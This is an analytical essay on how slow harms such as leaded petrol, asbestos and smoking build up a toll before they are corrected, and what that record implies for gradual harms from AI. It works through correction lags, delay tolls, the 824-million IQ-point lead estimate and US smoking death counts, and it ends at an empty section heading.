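# The Cumulative Toll of Slow Harms Before They Were Corrected

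## Slow harms, correction lags and how a toll is defined

A slow harm is damage that builds up over years through many small exposures or steps, with no single event that forces a response. Lead in petrol, cigarettes and unsafe cars are the usual examples. For decades, American children absorbed lead from exhaust fumes, losing an estimated 824 million IQ points before the government phased out leaded petrol. Smoking rates fell slowly after doctors had shown the danger, and cigarettes have killed some 20 million people in the United States since 1964. Carmakers sold vehicles without seat belts or crash-resistant cabins until regulators required better ones, and the US road-safety agency estimates that improvements since then have saved about 860,000 lives.

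A correction is a rule, a product change or a change of habit that substantially reduces such a harm. A correction came in all three cases, and people now cite that record as a reason for calm about artificial intelligence. Much of the damage that AI might do would also come slowly, through lost jobs, surveillance or a drift of power towards a few companies. How far the record justifies calm depends on what people lost before the corrections came, and on whether anyone could get it back.

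### The reassurance argument

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Slow harms build up over years, so people have time to notice them and respond.
2. Societies did respond to lead in petrol, smoking and unsafe cars, and brought each harm under some control.
3. Many of the harms AI may cause will build up slowly too.
4. So societies can handle slow harms from AI the same way.

In a July 2023 blog post, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote, "We didn't ban cars", and listed the speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws that people adopted instead. Fortune (2023) quoted the passage, and Samantha Murphy Kelly's CNN report on the post quoted the line "We've done it before." Gates acknowledged that there could be turbulence at the start but thought society could still come out ahead.

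Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make a more careful version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to bring large systemic harms, including job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power and mass surveillance, which they call extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". As policy, they prefer resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm when it comes, to precaution, which restricts a technology in advance. In their newsletter of the same name, they argue that slowness helps because AI does good or damage only when somebody deploys it, and deployment takes long enough to give people "many points of leverage" along the way. They added there that they should have been clearer about resilience as a response to diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

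Social theory offers some support for step 1. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the best-known scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them look on while their position erodes, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. His examples are the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who bargained and struck over AI. But he grants that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived. This concession matters more than he makes of it, because a harm has to fall before it counts as corrected. The Luddites' resistance shows that they noticed the harm, but the looms stayed.

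### Price and permanence

There are two quite different things to say against the argument, and they are easy to run together.

The price objection accepts that correction came but points to the harm done in the meantime. Nothing in steps 1 to 4 limits that harm, so a person could accept the whole argument and still expect AI to do damage on the scale of leaded petrol. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a good part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they review the early years of internet worms and viruses, which defenders eventually contained through bug bounties, better browsers and faster patching. They write that the transitions "were not smooth or painless", and find it plausible that government action on security would have reduced the damage. They also admit that governments have been slow to invest in resilience,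 which they attribute to the veto points and procedures that have accumulated in the American state. This is in tension with the comfort they take from slow adoption, because slow institutions can delay the response to AI as well as its spread.

The permanence objection is that some losses may never be corrected. Lead, smoking and cars left voters, courts and regulators able to act against the harm, but a shift of power might not. The usual example is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI systems replace their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this loss "effectively irreversible" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The general term for the obstacle is entrenchment, a state in which those who hold power can block attempts to take it back. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and his co-authors badly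 underrate how much people would resist before power became entrenched, but he counts lock-in among the mechanisms that will shape AI's future. He observes that sunk costs and routine can make a choice hard to reverse even if it was never the better option.

Gates himself now raises a further doubt about the move from step 3 to step 4. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he argues that the analogy with earlier technological revolutions breaks down because those took generations and ended by creating new work for human minds, whereas AI can substitute for those minds. One man's change of view is weak evidence, but he has named a condition that one can check. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay written against Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually, but that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.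 That seems right. Slow harms give people more time to respond, but whether they can use it depends on what the harm does to them in the meantime.

Evidence about prices cannot settle the question of permanence. For the price objection one has to count, and counting needs some definitions.

### The parts of a correction lag

The warning date is the earliest date at which, in an analyst's judgment, the evidence was good enough to justify action. The correction lag is the time from that date until the harm has substantially fallen.

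Dating the first credible warning takes judgment. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists in fourteen hazards worked out when the early warnings came, how people used or ignored them, and what resulted. The agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. For CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, it chooses 1974 but acknowledges that some would argue for earlier clues. Two careful people can differ by decades, and every estimate of the toll of delay depends on the date chosen.

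Five things use up the time: detection, proof, decision, phase-in and latency. Asbestos shows all of them at their worst.

Detection is the time it takes to spot the harm and follow it up. Most of it normally falls before the warning date, and so outside the lag, but some can fall after. In 1906 a doctor named Murray told a British committee about an asbestos worker who had said that nine fellow workers were dead. According to the European Environment Agency, nobody checked the claim or examined the survivors at the factory, although Lucy Deane had already proposed the sort of mortality statistics that would have helped.

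The proof stage runs from a credible suspicion to evidence that most experts accept. Murray treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, a mistake that lengthens this stage because it removes the reason to look. In the United States, doctors noticed that patients with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, often developed lung cancer. More than 30 years passed before anyone firmly established the link, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* In 1960 a book from the chemical company DuPont acknowledged that most authorities accepted the link, and in 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, tied workers' asbestos exposure to mesothelioma, an otherwise extremely rare cancer.

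The decision stage is the time between accepted proof and a rule or a change of product. According to the European Environment Agency, it is slow partly because the costs of preventive action are tangible, fall on identifiable parties and usually come soon, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and later. For example, a manufacturer can work out what a ban would cost it, but the people the ban would save do not know who they are.

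Phase-in is the time a correction takes to reach everyone after its adoption. The Dutch government has prohibited asbestos in new products since 1994, but older asbestos roofs are still exposed to the weather, and the government aims to have no new victims of exposure by 2040. If it meets that target, the phase-in will have taken 46 years.

Latency is the time between an exposure and the illness or death it causes. For mesothelioma it averages about 40 years, according to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. Because of latency, a harm is hard to detect at first, and deaths continue after the exposure has stopped.

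### Counting the gross toll and the delay toll

The gross toll is all the losses that analysts attribute to a harm over a stated period. The basic sum multiplies the number of people exposed each year by the average harm per person, then adds up the years:

$$G = \sum_{t} N_t \, h_t$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of people exposed in year $t$, and $h_t$ is the average harm per person from that exposure, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as deaths, illnesses or IQ points. Tolls in different units cannot be added together.

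The average can hide large differences between people. RIVM illustrates this with two colleagues, Ahmed and Rob, who breathe the same asbestos on the same job for less than a year. Ahmed is 66 and would be 106 after the average latency, so he will almost certainly die of something else first. Rob is 25 and would be 65. The same exposure therefore causes much more expected harm in a young workforce than in an old one, and an analyst who applies $h$ from one population to another can get the toll badly wrong.

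Some people exposed to a hazard die of other causes, so analysts estimate the attributable fraction, the share of deaths or cases that would not have occurred without the exposure.

The delay toll is the part of the gross toll that people would have avoided had correction begun at the warning date. It is the difference between two sums:

$$D = \sum_{t} N_t \, h_t \; - \; \sum_{t} N'_t \, h'_t$$

The first sum describes what happened. The second, with the primes, describes the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the correction had started on time. It has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

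Suppose a product harms 1,000 people a year from the day it goes on sale. A credible warning appears in year 10. The government decides to act in year 30, and the number of people harmed each year then falls evenly to zero over ten years.

| | Action in year 30 | Action at the warning, year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed before the decision | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmed during the ten-year phase-in | 5,000 | 5,000 |
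| Gross toll | 35,000 | 15,000 |

The delay toll is 20,000 people, or 20 years of waiting at 1,000 a year. It excludes 15,000 of the 35,000 total. The first 10,000 are excluded because nobody could have acted before there was a warning, and the 5,000 from the phase-in are excluded because the phase-in would have had the same toll whenever it began. Blaming all 35,000 on delay would overstate the delay toll by three quarters.

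The 20,000 figure depends on choices that can be disputed. An analyst who considers the early warning too weak, and dates the real one to year 20, gets 10,000. The counterfactual phase-in can also be disputed. If the product had no good substitute in year 10, so that an early phase-in would have taken 20 years, 10,000 people would have been harmed during it, the second sum would rise to 20,000, and the delay toll would fall to 15,000. Defenders of an industry tend to make arguments like these, and the arguments sometimes have merit.

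One can also calculate how many people a correction spared from harm. If nobody had ever acted, the product would have harmed 50,000 people by year 50. It harmed 35,000, so the correction had spared 15,000 by then, and it spares another 1,000 every year after. But the delay still harmed 20,000 people. Figures for lives saved count only the people a correction spared, so a large figure is not evidence that the correction was prompt.

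*Ban of asbestos has saved lives*, published in Atlas of Science, does this subtraction for Sweden. It compares people born in the 1940s, who started work while asbestos was common, with people born between 1955 and 1979, who mostly started after its use had dropped. At the older group's rates, adjusted for age and sex, the younger group would have had about 155 cases of mesothelioma of the lung lining between 1988 and 2012, but it had 35. The article attributes the difference of about 120 to the ban together with a "well-informed market". Most of the avoided cases would probably have appeared after 2012, since nobody in the younger group was over 57 by then and the disease takes 40 years on average to develop.

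### Stopping new losses and restoring old ones

A correction stops new losses but does not necessarily restore old ones. For example, if the invented product kills people ten years after exposure, the first deaths occur in year 10, which is perhaps what prompts the warning. By the time the government acts in year 30, 20,000 people have died and another 15,000 will die. Of those 15,000, 10,000 were exposed before the decision, so no rule can now prevent their deaths. The death rate stays the same for ten years after the decision.

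The Dutch government still counts roughly 1,000 asbestos-related deaths a year, three decades after it banned new asbestos products. It lets victims apply for financial compensation, which may matter a great deal to them but does not reverse the damage to their lungs.

A loss is recoverable if later action can restore it, either for the same people or for society, and irreversible if no later action can restore it at any realistic cost. Society can recover from a loss even when the people who suffered it do not. For example, a country that cleans up its air can raise a new generation of children without lead in their blood, but the adults who grew up breathing the fumes do not recover.

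People who lose power, such as voting rights or bargaining power, can in principle regain it within their lifetimes, but the loss may take away their means of doing so. Death is irreversible for the person who dies, yet the survivors remain free to ban the product the next year. In the invented example, a loss of power that prevented its own correction would mean that the decision in year 30 never happens. The delay toll, measured against the 15,000 under prompt action, would then reach 85,000 by year 100 and keep rising by 1,000 every year.

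## IQ points lost to lead in the United States

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimate that people alive in the United States in 2015 had lost a total of 824,097,690 IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 a person. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so nobody would notice a change of 2.6 points in one person. But Holtcamp points out in *Brain Tax* (2012) that effects researchers call clinically insignificant for an individual child can still be a substantial burden on a whole population.

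The calculation is the basic one for a gross toll, but McFarland and colleagues had to estimate both the exposures and the average harm. Nobody had measured blood lead in a national sample of American children before 1976, so they predicted the earlier levels from petrol statistics. They took the harm per person from an older study of 1,333 other children.

### From blood samples to IQ points

The blood lead measurements come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes blood from a representative sample of people. McFarland and colleagues used results collected between 1976 and 2016 from 11,616 children aged one to four. They sorted the children into seven bands by blood lead level, from under 5 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) to 30 and above. In 2015 the CDC treated 5 µg/dL as the threshold for clinical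 concern, and it has since lowered the threshold to 3.5.

There were no such samples for 1940 to 1975. For 1976 to 1993, the researchers had both blood samples and petrol statistics, so they fitted curves relating the share of children in each band to the amount of leaded petrol Americans used. The fit was close, with petrol use accounting for 93% of the variation between years in the lowest band. They then used these curves to estimate the shares for 1940 to 1975 from that period's petrol statistics.

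This method assumes that petrol and blood lead had the same relationship in 1950 as in 1980. The curve for the lowest band puts 87% of children under 5 µg/dL when there is no leaded petrol, so the other 13% must get their lead from other sources, such as paint or pipes. Projecting the curve backwards assumes this background was the same in the 1940s. McFarland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underpredicted high exposures from paint and pipes. To support their method, they cite comparisons across countries in which blood lead rose and fell with petrol lead, though the changes came at different times in different places. This is decent evidence for the method, but not for the estimate in any particular year.

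The curve is also slightly off at the peak, because with the coefficients as printed its lowest possible value is about minus 2%, and a share of children cannot be negative. This probably partly explains the result that exactly 100.0% of people born between 1966 and 1975 exceeded 5 µg/dL.

The step from blood lead to IQ rests on Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*. They pooled seven studies that had followed children from birth or infancy, in Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, the Australian town of Port Pirie, and Yugoslavia. Most of the children took an IQ test between the ages of about five and seven. After adjusting for study site, the mother's IQ and education, birth weight and a score for the home environment, Lanphear and colleagues found that IQ falls with the logarithm of blood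 lead. For a rise from $a$ to $b$ µg/dL:

$$\text{IQ loss} = 2.70 \times \ln\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

Each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, so the first few micrograms do the most damage. An increase from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL lowers IQ by 3.9 points, from 10 to 20 by another 1.9, and from 20 to 30 by another 1.1. The total loss is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4).

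In a cost-benefit analysis of removing lead paint from homes, Gould (2009), in *Childhood Lead Poisoning*, replaced the curve with three straight lines: 0.513 points per µg/dL between 2 and 10, 0.19 between 10 and 20, and 0.11 above that. McFarland and colleagues adopted her conversion. They took the midpoint of each band, worked out the IQ loss at that level, multiplied it by the number of people in the band and added up the results. For someone in the top band, at an assumed 32.5 µg/dL, the loss is

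$$8 \times 0.513 + 10 \times 0.19 + 12.5 \times 0.11 \approx 7.4$$

which matches the average they give for people above 30 µg/dL.

The table below rebuilds the rest of the sum in the same way. The numbers of people come from McFarland and colleagues, and the losses are calculated from Gould's slopes at each midpoint, assuming no loss below 2 µg/dL.

| Childhood blood lead (µg/dL) | People alive in 2015 (millions) | Points lost per person | Total points lost (millions) |
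|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 130.8 | 0.3 | 34 |
| 5–9.9 | 71.0 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 10–14.9 | 45.0 | 4.6 | 206 |
| 15–19.9 | 29.0 | 5.5 | 160 |
| 20–24.9 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 98 |
| 25–29.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 36 |
| 30 and over | 4.7 | 7.4 | 35 |

This comes to about 768 million IQ points, 7% less than the published total. The gap probably comes from the lowest blood lead band. The totals would agree if the 131 million people in that band had averaged 3.3 µg/dL instead of the midpoint of 2.5.

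More than half of the reconstructed total of lost IQ points comes from people whose blood lead levels were between 5 and 15 µg/dL in childhood. The ten million people with levels of 25 or above account for only 9%. The total therefore depends mainly on how steeply IQ falls at low and moderate levels, where the evidence is most disputed.

### The people who lost most

People born in 1961–65 lost an average of 4.8 IQ points, those born in 1966–70 lost 5.9, and those born in 1971–75 lost 5.7. Multiplying by the size of each group gives losses of 107 million, 123 million and 116 million points, respectively. The three groups make up a fifth of the population but account for about 346 million points, or 42% of the total. They were all born before the blood surveys began, so their losses are estimated entirely from predicted exposures.

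Gould estimated that the 28 million American children aged six and under in 2006 had lost between 9.3 and 13.1 million IQ points to lead, or 0.3 to 0.5 each. McFarland and colleagues used her slopes, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable. They imply that the loss per child fell by more than 90% from its peak. Average blood lead in young children fell from 14.9 µg/dL in 1976 to 1.7 in 2006. This decline did not help people already in their thirties and forties, because the deficits, according to McFarland and colleagues, largely persist and in some cases get worse.

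Averages by year of birth hide differences within each group. Between 1976 and 1980, the average blood lead level among children aged three to five was 14.9 µg/dL for white children and 20.8 for Black children. On Gould's slopes, that gap amounts to only about one IQ point, because the curve is so flat at those levels. Any estimate of who bore the loss depends heavily on whether the curve is that flat.

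A loss of 7.4 IQ points would move people into the range of intellectual disability, below 70, only if they would otherwise have scored between 70 and about 77. McFarland and colleagues write that it is enough to do so for people with an IQ below 85, which is too broad a group.

Their paper also gives two figures for the share of people born in 1956–60 who had more than 5 µg/dL, about 99% in the text and 93.7% in the table. The table's head count, 20.2 million out of 21.6 million, agrees with its percentage, so the text is probably wrong. If the text were right, another 1.1 million people would move out of the lowest band, which would add about 3 million IQ points to the total loss, an increase of well under 1%.

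### What the total covers

The figure of 824 million lost IQ points covers only people alive in 2015, so it is smaller than the total lost to lead over time. It excludes, for example, an American born in 1966 who died in 2014. It also excludes the 17 million people alive in 2015 who were born before 1940, because the exposure estimates start in that year. Leaving those 17 million out of the average raises the loss per person from 2.6 points to 2.7.

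The estimate also covers only IQ. McFarland and colleagues list other outcomes that researchers believe lead influences, including crime, personality, mental illness, heart disease, kidney disease and the ageing of the brain, and call for similar estimates of each. IQ is not a very good proxy for these. In the Dunedin Study, which has followed the same people for decades, children with more lead in their blood had moved somewhat further down the social scale by midlife. IQ loss explained only an estimated 40% of that association.

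The total of 824 million IQ points includes losses from lead in paint, pipes and every other source, because a blood sample does not reveal where the lead came from. Writers often attribute the whole total to leaded petrol, as *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* does. The total also covers children born as late as 2015, by which time leaded petrol contributed little. Gould attributes about 70% of children's exposure in her period to lead paint. McFarland and colleagues regard petrol as the dominant source from the 1940s until the late 1980s, so most of the loss is probably due to petrol, but they do not divide the total by source. They also do not estimate how much of the loss an earlier phase-out would have prevented, which depends on how seriously one takes the warnings that followed the first sale of leaded petrol in 1923.

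### The dispute over the size of the effect

The paper gives margins of error only for the number of people exposed. For example, the margin on the 170 million people above 5 µg/dL is 2.8 million, or less than 2%. The IQ loss is much less certain. Scaling the total IQ loss in proportion to the confidence interval that Lanphear and colleagues report gives a range of about 500 million to 1.1 billion points. That range covers only sampling error, which has not been critics' main concern.

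The main worry is confounding. Children with more lead in their blood tend to have had other disadvantages that also lower test scores. In the pooled data, adjusting for home, mother and birth weight cut the slope from 4.66 to 2.70, a fall of 42%, and better controls might cut it further. Lanphear and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors, such as a mother's depression, may have left some confounding, and that an observational study cannot prove cause on its own. They cite experiments with rodents and primates as supporting evidence. They also note that the estimated effect of lead barely changed in studies that controlled for breast-feeding and iron status. *Blood Lead Concentrations < 10 μg/dL and Child Intelligence*, another cohort study, found that adding household income, crowding and breast-feeding to its model changed the estimated IQs by no more than 5%.

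Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020), who all work for the consultancy Ramboll, reanalysed the pooled data in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*. They let the effect of lead vary with the mother's IQ, her education and the home environment, and concluded that below 5 µg/dL these factors may exceed or obscure any effect of lead. They do not dispute the harm at higher levels, and they acknowledge that limits in the data make predictions at low doses questionable.

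They also cite research in which parental IQ and social factors explain over 50% of the variance in children's cognition, against 1–2% for lead. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share of variance measures only how much lead explains the differences between children. If every child had the same blood lead, lead would explain none of those differences, even if it had lowered every child's IQ by five points.

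If lead had no effect below 5 µg/dL, a stronger assumption than Van Landingham and colleagues make, about 470 million of the rebuilt 768 million points would remain on Gould's slopes. About 400 million would remain on Lanphear's original curve, which is steeper at low blood lead levels. The low-dose objection could therefore remove a large part of the estimate, but the rest comes from exposures that the critics accept are harmful.

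The low end of the curve is based on little data. Only 103 of the 1,333 children never had a blood-lead reading of 7.5 µg/dL or more, and 69 of those 103 lived in Rochester. Leaving Rochester out lowered the overall slope from 2.70 to 2.36, the largest drop from omitting any single site.

Newer work covers far more children at these levels. *Early-Life Low Lead Levels and Academic Achievement in Childhood and Adolescence* (2025) linked the birth certificates of children born in Iowa between 1989 and 2010 to their lead tests and school results. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Study: Even low lead exposure in early childhood tied to academic decline*, it included up to 305,256 children, of whom 37.7%, or roughly 115,000, had less than 3.5 µg/dL. Even among these children, more lead was associated with lower scores. But birth certificates do not record the mother's IQ, one of the strongest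 confounders in the pooled data. Another study, described in ECHO's *Early-Life Airborne Lead Exposure Associated With Lower IQ and Self-Control*, estimated the exposure of more than 3,000 children from their home addresses and historical records of lead in the air. Children with high exposure had lower average IQs between the ages of four and eight. But neighbourhoods with dirtier air differ in other ways, so this approach has its own confounding problem.

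Claire Ernhart, whose Cleveland study was one of the seven, raised a different objection. Lanphear and colleagues had based their main result on the blood lead measured closest to the IQ test, because it predicted IQ best. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, argued that this stronger association might reflect background factors that the analysis had not properly controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had decided in advance to use whichever measure was most strongly associated with IQ, and that Ernhart had at first agreed. Fixing the rule in advance guards against running many analyses and reporting the best one, but it does not answer her point, since the measure with the strongest association could also be the most confounded.

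The choice of slope matters moderately. The slope is 2.70 for lead at the time of the test, 2.04 for lead between the ages of six months and two years, and 3.04 for the lifetime average. McFarland and colleagues applied the 2.70 slope to children aged one to four, though it does not quite fit that age group. The early-childhood slope would lower their total to roughly 620 million IQ points, and the lifetime slope would raise it to about 930 million.

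Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect, could also have inflated the slope. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues adjusted for it in a meta-analysis of lead and learning, and their benchmark is a loss of 0.12 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the natural log of blood lead. That is about 1.8 IQ points, a third less than the 2.70 from the pooled study, and it would lower the American total to about 550 million. The conversion is rough because they were studying learning outcomes in general, with poorer countries in mind. Even with the smaller slope, they attribute over a fifth of the learning gap between rich and poor countries to lead.

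All the estimates in that meta-analysis are non-experimental. Natural experiments, in which exposure changes for reasons unrelated to the families, would be better evidence. The Center for Global Development discusses two studies of children near plants that recycle lead-acid batteries. Both compare the change in test scores after exposure began with trends in unaffected places. Neither has data on blood lead, so nobody can convert the results to points per µg/dL and compare them with the pooled slope.

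Several teams have reanalyzed the pooled data. Crump, Van Landingham and colleagues published *A statistical reevaluation of the data used in the Lanphear et al. (2005) pooled-analysis* in 2013. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction*, a study of children in Flanders, cites a re-evaluation of the data as confirmation that the steeper effect at low levels was robust. The original team, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, corrected a mistake in *Erratum* (2019). They had used only the performance score, one part of the IQ test, for the children in Boston. This cannot have distorted the result much, because leaving out any one site, including Boston, had kept the slope between 2.36 and 2.94. *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology* also analyzes the same 1,333 children. Agreement among these teams shows that the calculations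 are sound, but it is not independent confirmation because they used the same data.

The strongest independent support for the pooled study is that its basic finding predates it. *Low-level lead exposure and children's IQ* (Schwartz, 1994) combined earlier studies and found no sign of a safe threshold, down to a blood lead level of 1 µg/dL in the study with the lowest exposures. Schwartz judged the link between lead and lower IQ to be causal, partly because 10 µg/dL impairs a broad range of cognitive functions in primates.

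Most of these criticisms would lower the estimate of 824 million points, although McFarland and colleagues think they may have underestimated the loss, since a blood test does not fully capture the lead a child absorbs over the years. Combining the Crawfurd slope with an assumption of no effect below 5 µg/dL would still give a loss of around 300 million points, and would probably correct for some of the same confounding twice. A loss of several hundred million points is therefore well supported, but the evidence is not precise enough to justify a nine-digit figure.

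### The global estimate

Other countries are still losing IQ points to lead on a larger scale. In *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023) estimated that lead exposure in 2019 caused children under five worldwide to lose 765 million IQ points and 5.5 million adults to die of cardiovascular disease, according to Pure Earth's *Summary of Findings* (2023). Pure Earth, which campaigns against pollution, adds that the IQ loss in low- and middle-income countries was nearly 80% higher than an earlier estimate.

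Medical Xpress (2023) reports an average loss of nearly six points per child in developing countries. At that rate, 765 million points corresponds to about 130 million children, close to the number born worldwide in a year, so the figure looks like an annual loss. If so, the world was losing almost as many points every year as living Americans had lost over 76 years of births. The dispute above also affects this comparison, because Larsen and Sánchez-Triana took their IQ curve from Crump and colleagues, who had used data on the same 1,333 children.

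The estimate of deaths is more contentious. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which produces the Global Burden of Disease estimates, attributed about 850,000 deaths in 2019 to high blood pressure caused by lead. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana consider this a massive undercount because lead also damages the heart and arteries in other ways, such as by hardening the arteries (WYSO, 2023). They included those effects using a 2020 model based on American data and got a figure more than six times as high. Most of the difference comes from which effects each team counted, and the larger figure assumes that a relationship found in Americans holds everywhere. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* reports that the latest Global Burden of Disease estimates are substantially higher than before.

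Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put the combined cost of the deaths and the lost IQ at $6 trillion, or 6.9% of the world's output in 2019, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion. According to MDedge, the main limitation is that many countries have no measurements of blood lead, so the researchers had to rely on estimates. They call for regular national surveys like those the United States has run since 1976.

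## Deaths from smoking after its danger was established

Deaths from smoking are hard to count from death certificates, because a certificate normally gives a disease, such as lung cancer or a heart attack, that also kills people who have never smoked. For most individual smokers, nobody can tell whether cigarettes caused the death.

Oregon's death certificate includes the question "Did tobacco use contribute to death?", with the possible answers yes, probably, no and unknown. In one state table, the answer was "unknown" for 23.5% of deaths from causes that the CDC does not link to tobacco. The same table lists 23 sudden infant deaths, none of them linked to tobacco. Smoking in pregnancy is an established cause of sudden infant death, however, and at the national rate it would explain about four of the 23.

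Researchers therefore estimate the toll for whole populations, by comparing how often smokers and people who have never smoked die of each disease.

### The attributable fraction

Suppose that a share $p$ of the population smokes, and that smokers die of some disease at $RR$ times the rate of people who have never smoked. $RR$ is the relative risk. If never-smokers die at a rate $r$, the whole population dies at a rate of $r[1 + p(RR-1)]$, of which $r\,p(RR-1)$ is the excess due to smoking. Dividing the excess by the whole gives the attributable fraction:

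$$AF = \frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}$$

An epidemiologist named Levin proposed this calculation in 1953 and used it to estimate that smoking caused 62% to 92% of the lung cancers in the groups he examined. The CDC still relies on it, as the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) explains. (The Surgeon General is the federal government's leading spokesman on public health.)

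Sudden infant death makes a simple example, because there is only one exposure to consider. In 2005–09 about 12.3% of American mothers smoked in the last three months of pregnancy, and their babies were 2.7 times as likely to die this way as other babies:

$$AF = \frac{0.123 \times (2.7-1)}{1+0.123 \times (2.7-1)} = \frac{0.209}{1.209} \approx 0.173$$

Smoking accounts for about 17% of sudden infant deaths. The CDC attributes 401 of these deaths a year to smoking, which implies a total of roughly 2,300 a year.

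Adults are more complicated because many of them have quit, and quitting lowers the risk without removing it. The formula then needs a term for current smokers ($c$) and another for former smokers ($f$):

$$AF = \frac{p_c(RR_c-1)+p_f(RR_f-1)}{1+p_c(RR_c-1)+p_f(RR_f-1)}$$

In 1999, 10.5% of American men aged 65 and over smoked and 57.9% had given up. In a pooled analysis of five cohort studies, which follow the same people for years and record who dies, current smokers died at about 2.8 times the rate of never-smokers, and former smokers at about 1.5 times. Multiplying each group's share of the population by its extra risk gives 0.105 × 1.8 = 0.189 for current smokers and 0.579 × 0.5 = 0.290 for former smokers. These add up to 0.479, so the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking is 0.479 / 1.479, or 32%. This estimate is rough because the relative risks come from men and women aged 55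 and over in the following decade. Former smokers account for three-fifths of the attributable deaths, despite their much smaller extra risk, because there were more than five times as many of them as current smokers.

In Australia in 2019, current smoking caused 59% of smoking deaths among people aged 45 to 74, but past smoking caused 73% of those among people aged 75 and over, according to *Relationship of tobacco smoking to cause-specific mortality*.

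To get a national total, the CDC calculates the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking for each disease, sex and age group, multiplies it by the number of people in that group who died of the disease, and adds up the results.

### Twenty million deaths, or eighteen

The U.S. Surgeon General estimated that smoking killed 20.83 million Americans between 1965 and 2014. The count starts after the office's first report on smoking, in 1964, but other bodies had named cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer before then.

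| Cause of death | Deaths, 1965–2014 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular and metabolic diseases | 7,787,000 | 37% |
| Cancers | 6,587,000 | 32% |
| Lung diseases other than cancer | 3,804,000 | 18% |
| Heart disease from second-hand smoke | 2,194,000 | 11% |
| Lung cancer from second-hand smoke | 263,000 | 1% |
| Conditions related to pregnancy and birth | 108,000 | 0.5% |
| Home fires | 86,000 | 0.4% |

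Some rows are much more reliable than others. The estimate that second-hand smoke killed 2.5 million non-smokers is probably the least reliable, because nobody had estimated those deaths for the years before 1990. The CDC applied later annual rates back to 1965, even though non-smokers breathed much more smoke in the earlier decades. The Surgeon General's total is 20.83 million, but the methods chapter arrives at 20.4 million, and nearly all of the gap comes from second-hand smoke. The figure for fire deaths is also rough, because the chapter allows 50,000 for 1965–79 on the basis of 2,000 a year, which would make 30,000, but the difference is small in a total of 20 million.

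The CDC projected deaths for the last five years by assuming that the 480,000 a year it had estimated for 2005–09 would continue, which added 2.4 million to the total.

In the same month, January 2014, the Yale biostatistician Theodore Holford and his colleagues published a lower estimate, 17.7 million smoking-related deaths between 1964 and 2012, in *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*. According to Fred Hutch's *8 million lives saved over 50 years by quitting smoking* (2014), they used national surveys from 1965 to 2009 to reconstruct the smoking histories of successive generations. They then combined these histories with national death rates and relative risks to estimate how many more people had died than would have if everyone had died at the rate of never-smokers.

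The two counts nearly agree when they cover roughly the same deaths and years. Kenneth Warner, one of Holford's co-authors, wrote in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) that the paper had left out second-hand smoke and the years 2013 and 2014. The Surgeon General's total includes 2.46 million deaths from second-hand smoke, another 0.19 million infant and fire deaths, and about 0.87 million deaths of adult smokers in those two years. Without them, the total is 17.3 million, within 3% of Holford's figure. Some of the remaining gap comes from 1964, which only Holford counts.

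The total from adding up deaths by disease closely agrees with the total calculated from overall death rates. This is reassuring, though the two teams used some of the same surveys and cohorts. It also leaves little point in arguing over whether smoking killed 18 million Americans or 20 million. The difference depends mostly on whether the count includes people who breathed someone else's smoke, and a count of the harm cigarettes did should include them.

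Holford and colleagues focused mainly on the deaths that tobacco control had avoided, which they estimated at 8.0 million (range 7.4 to 8.3 million). According to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*, that is 31% of the deaths expected without tobacco control. The share rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% in 2004–12, so more than half of the expected deaths still happened after 40 years of tobacco control.

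### Confounding and changing risks

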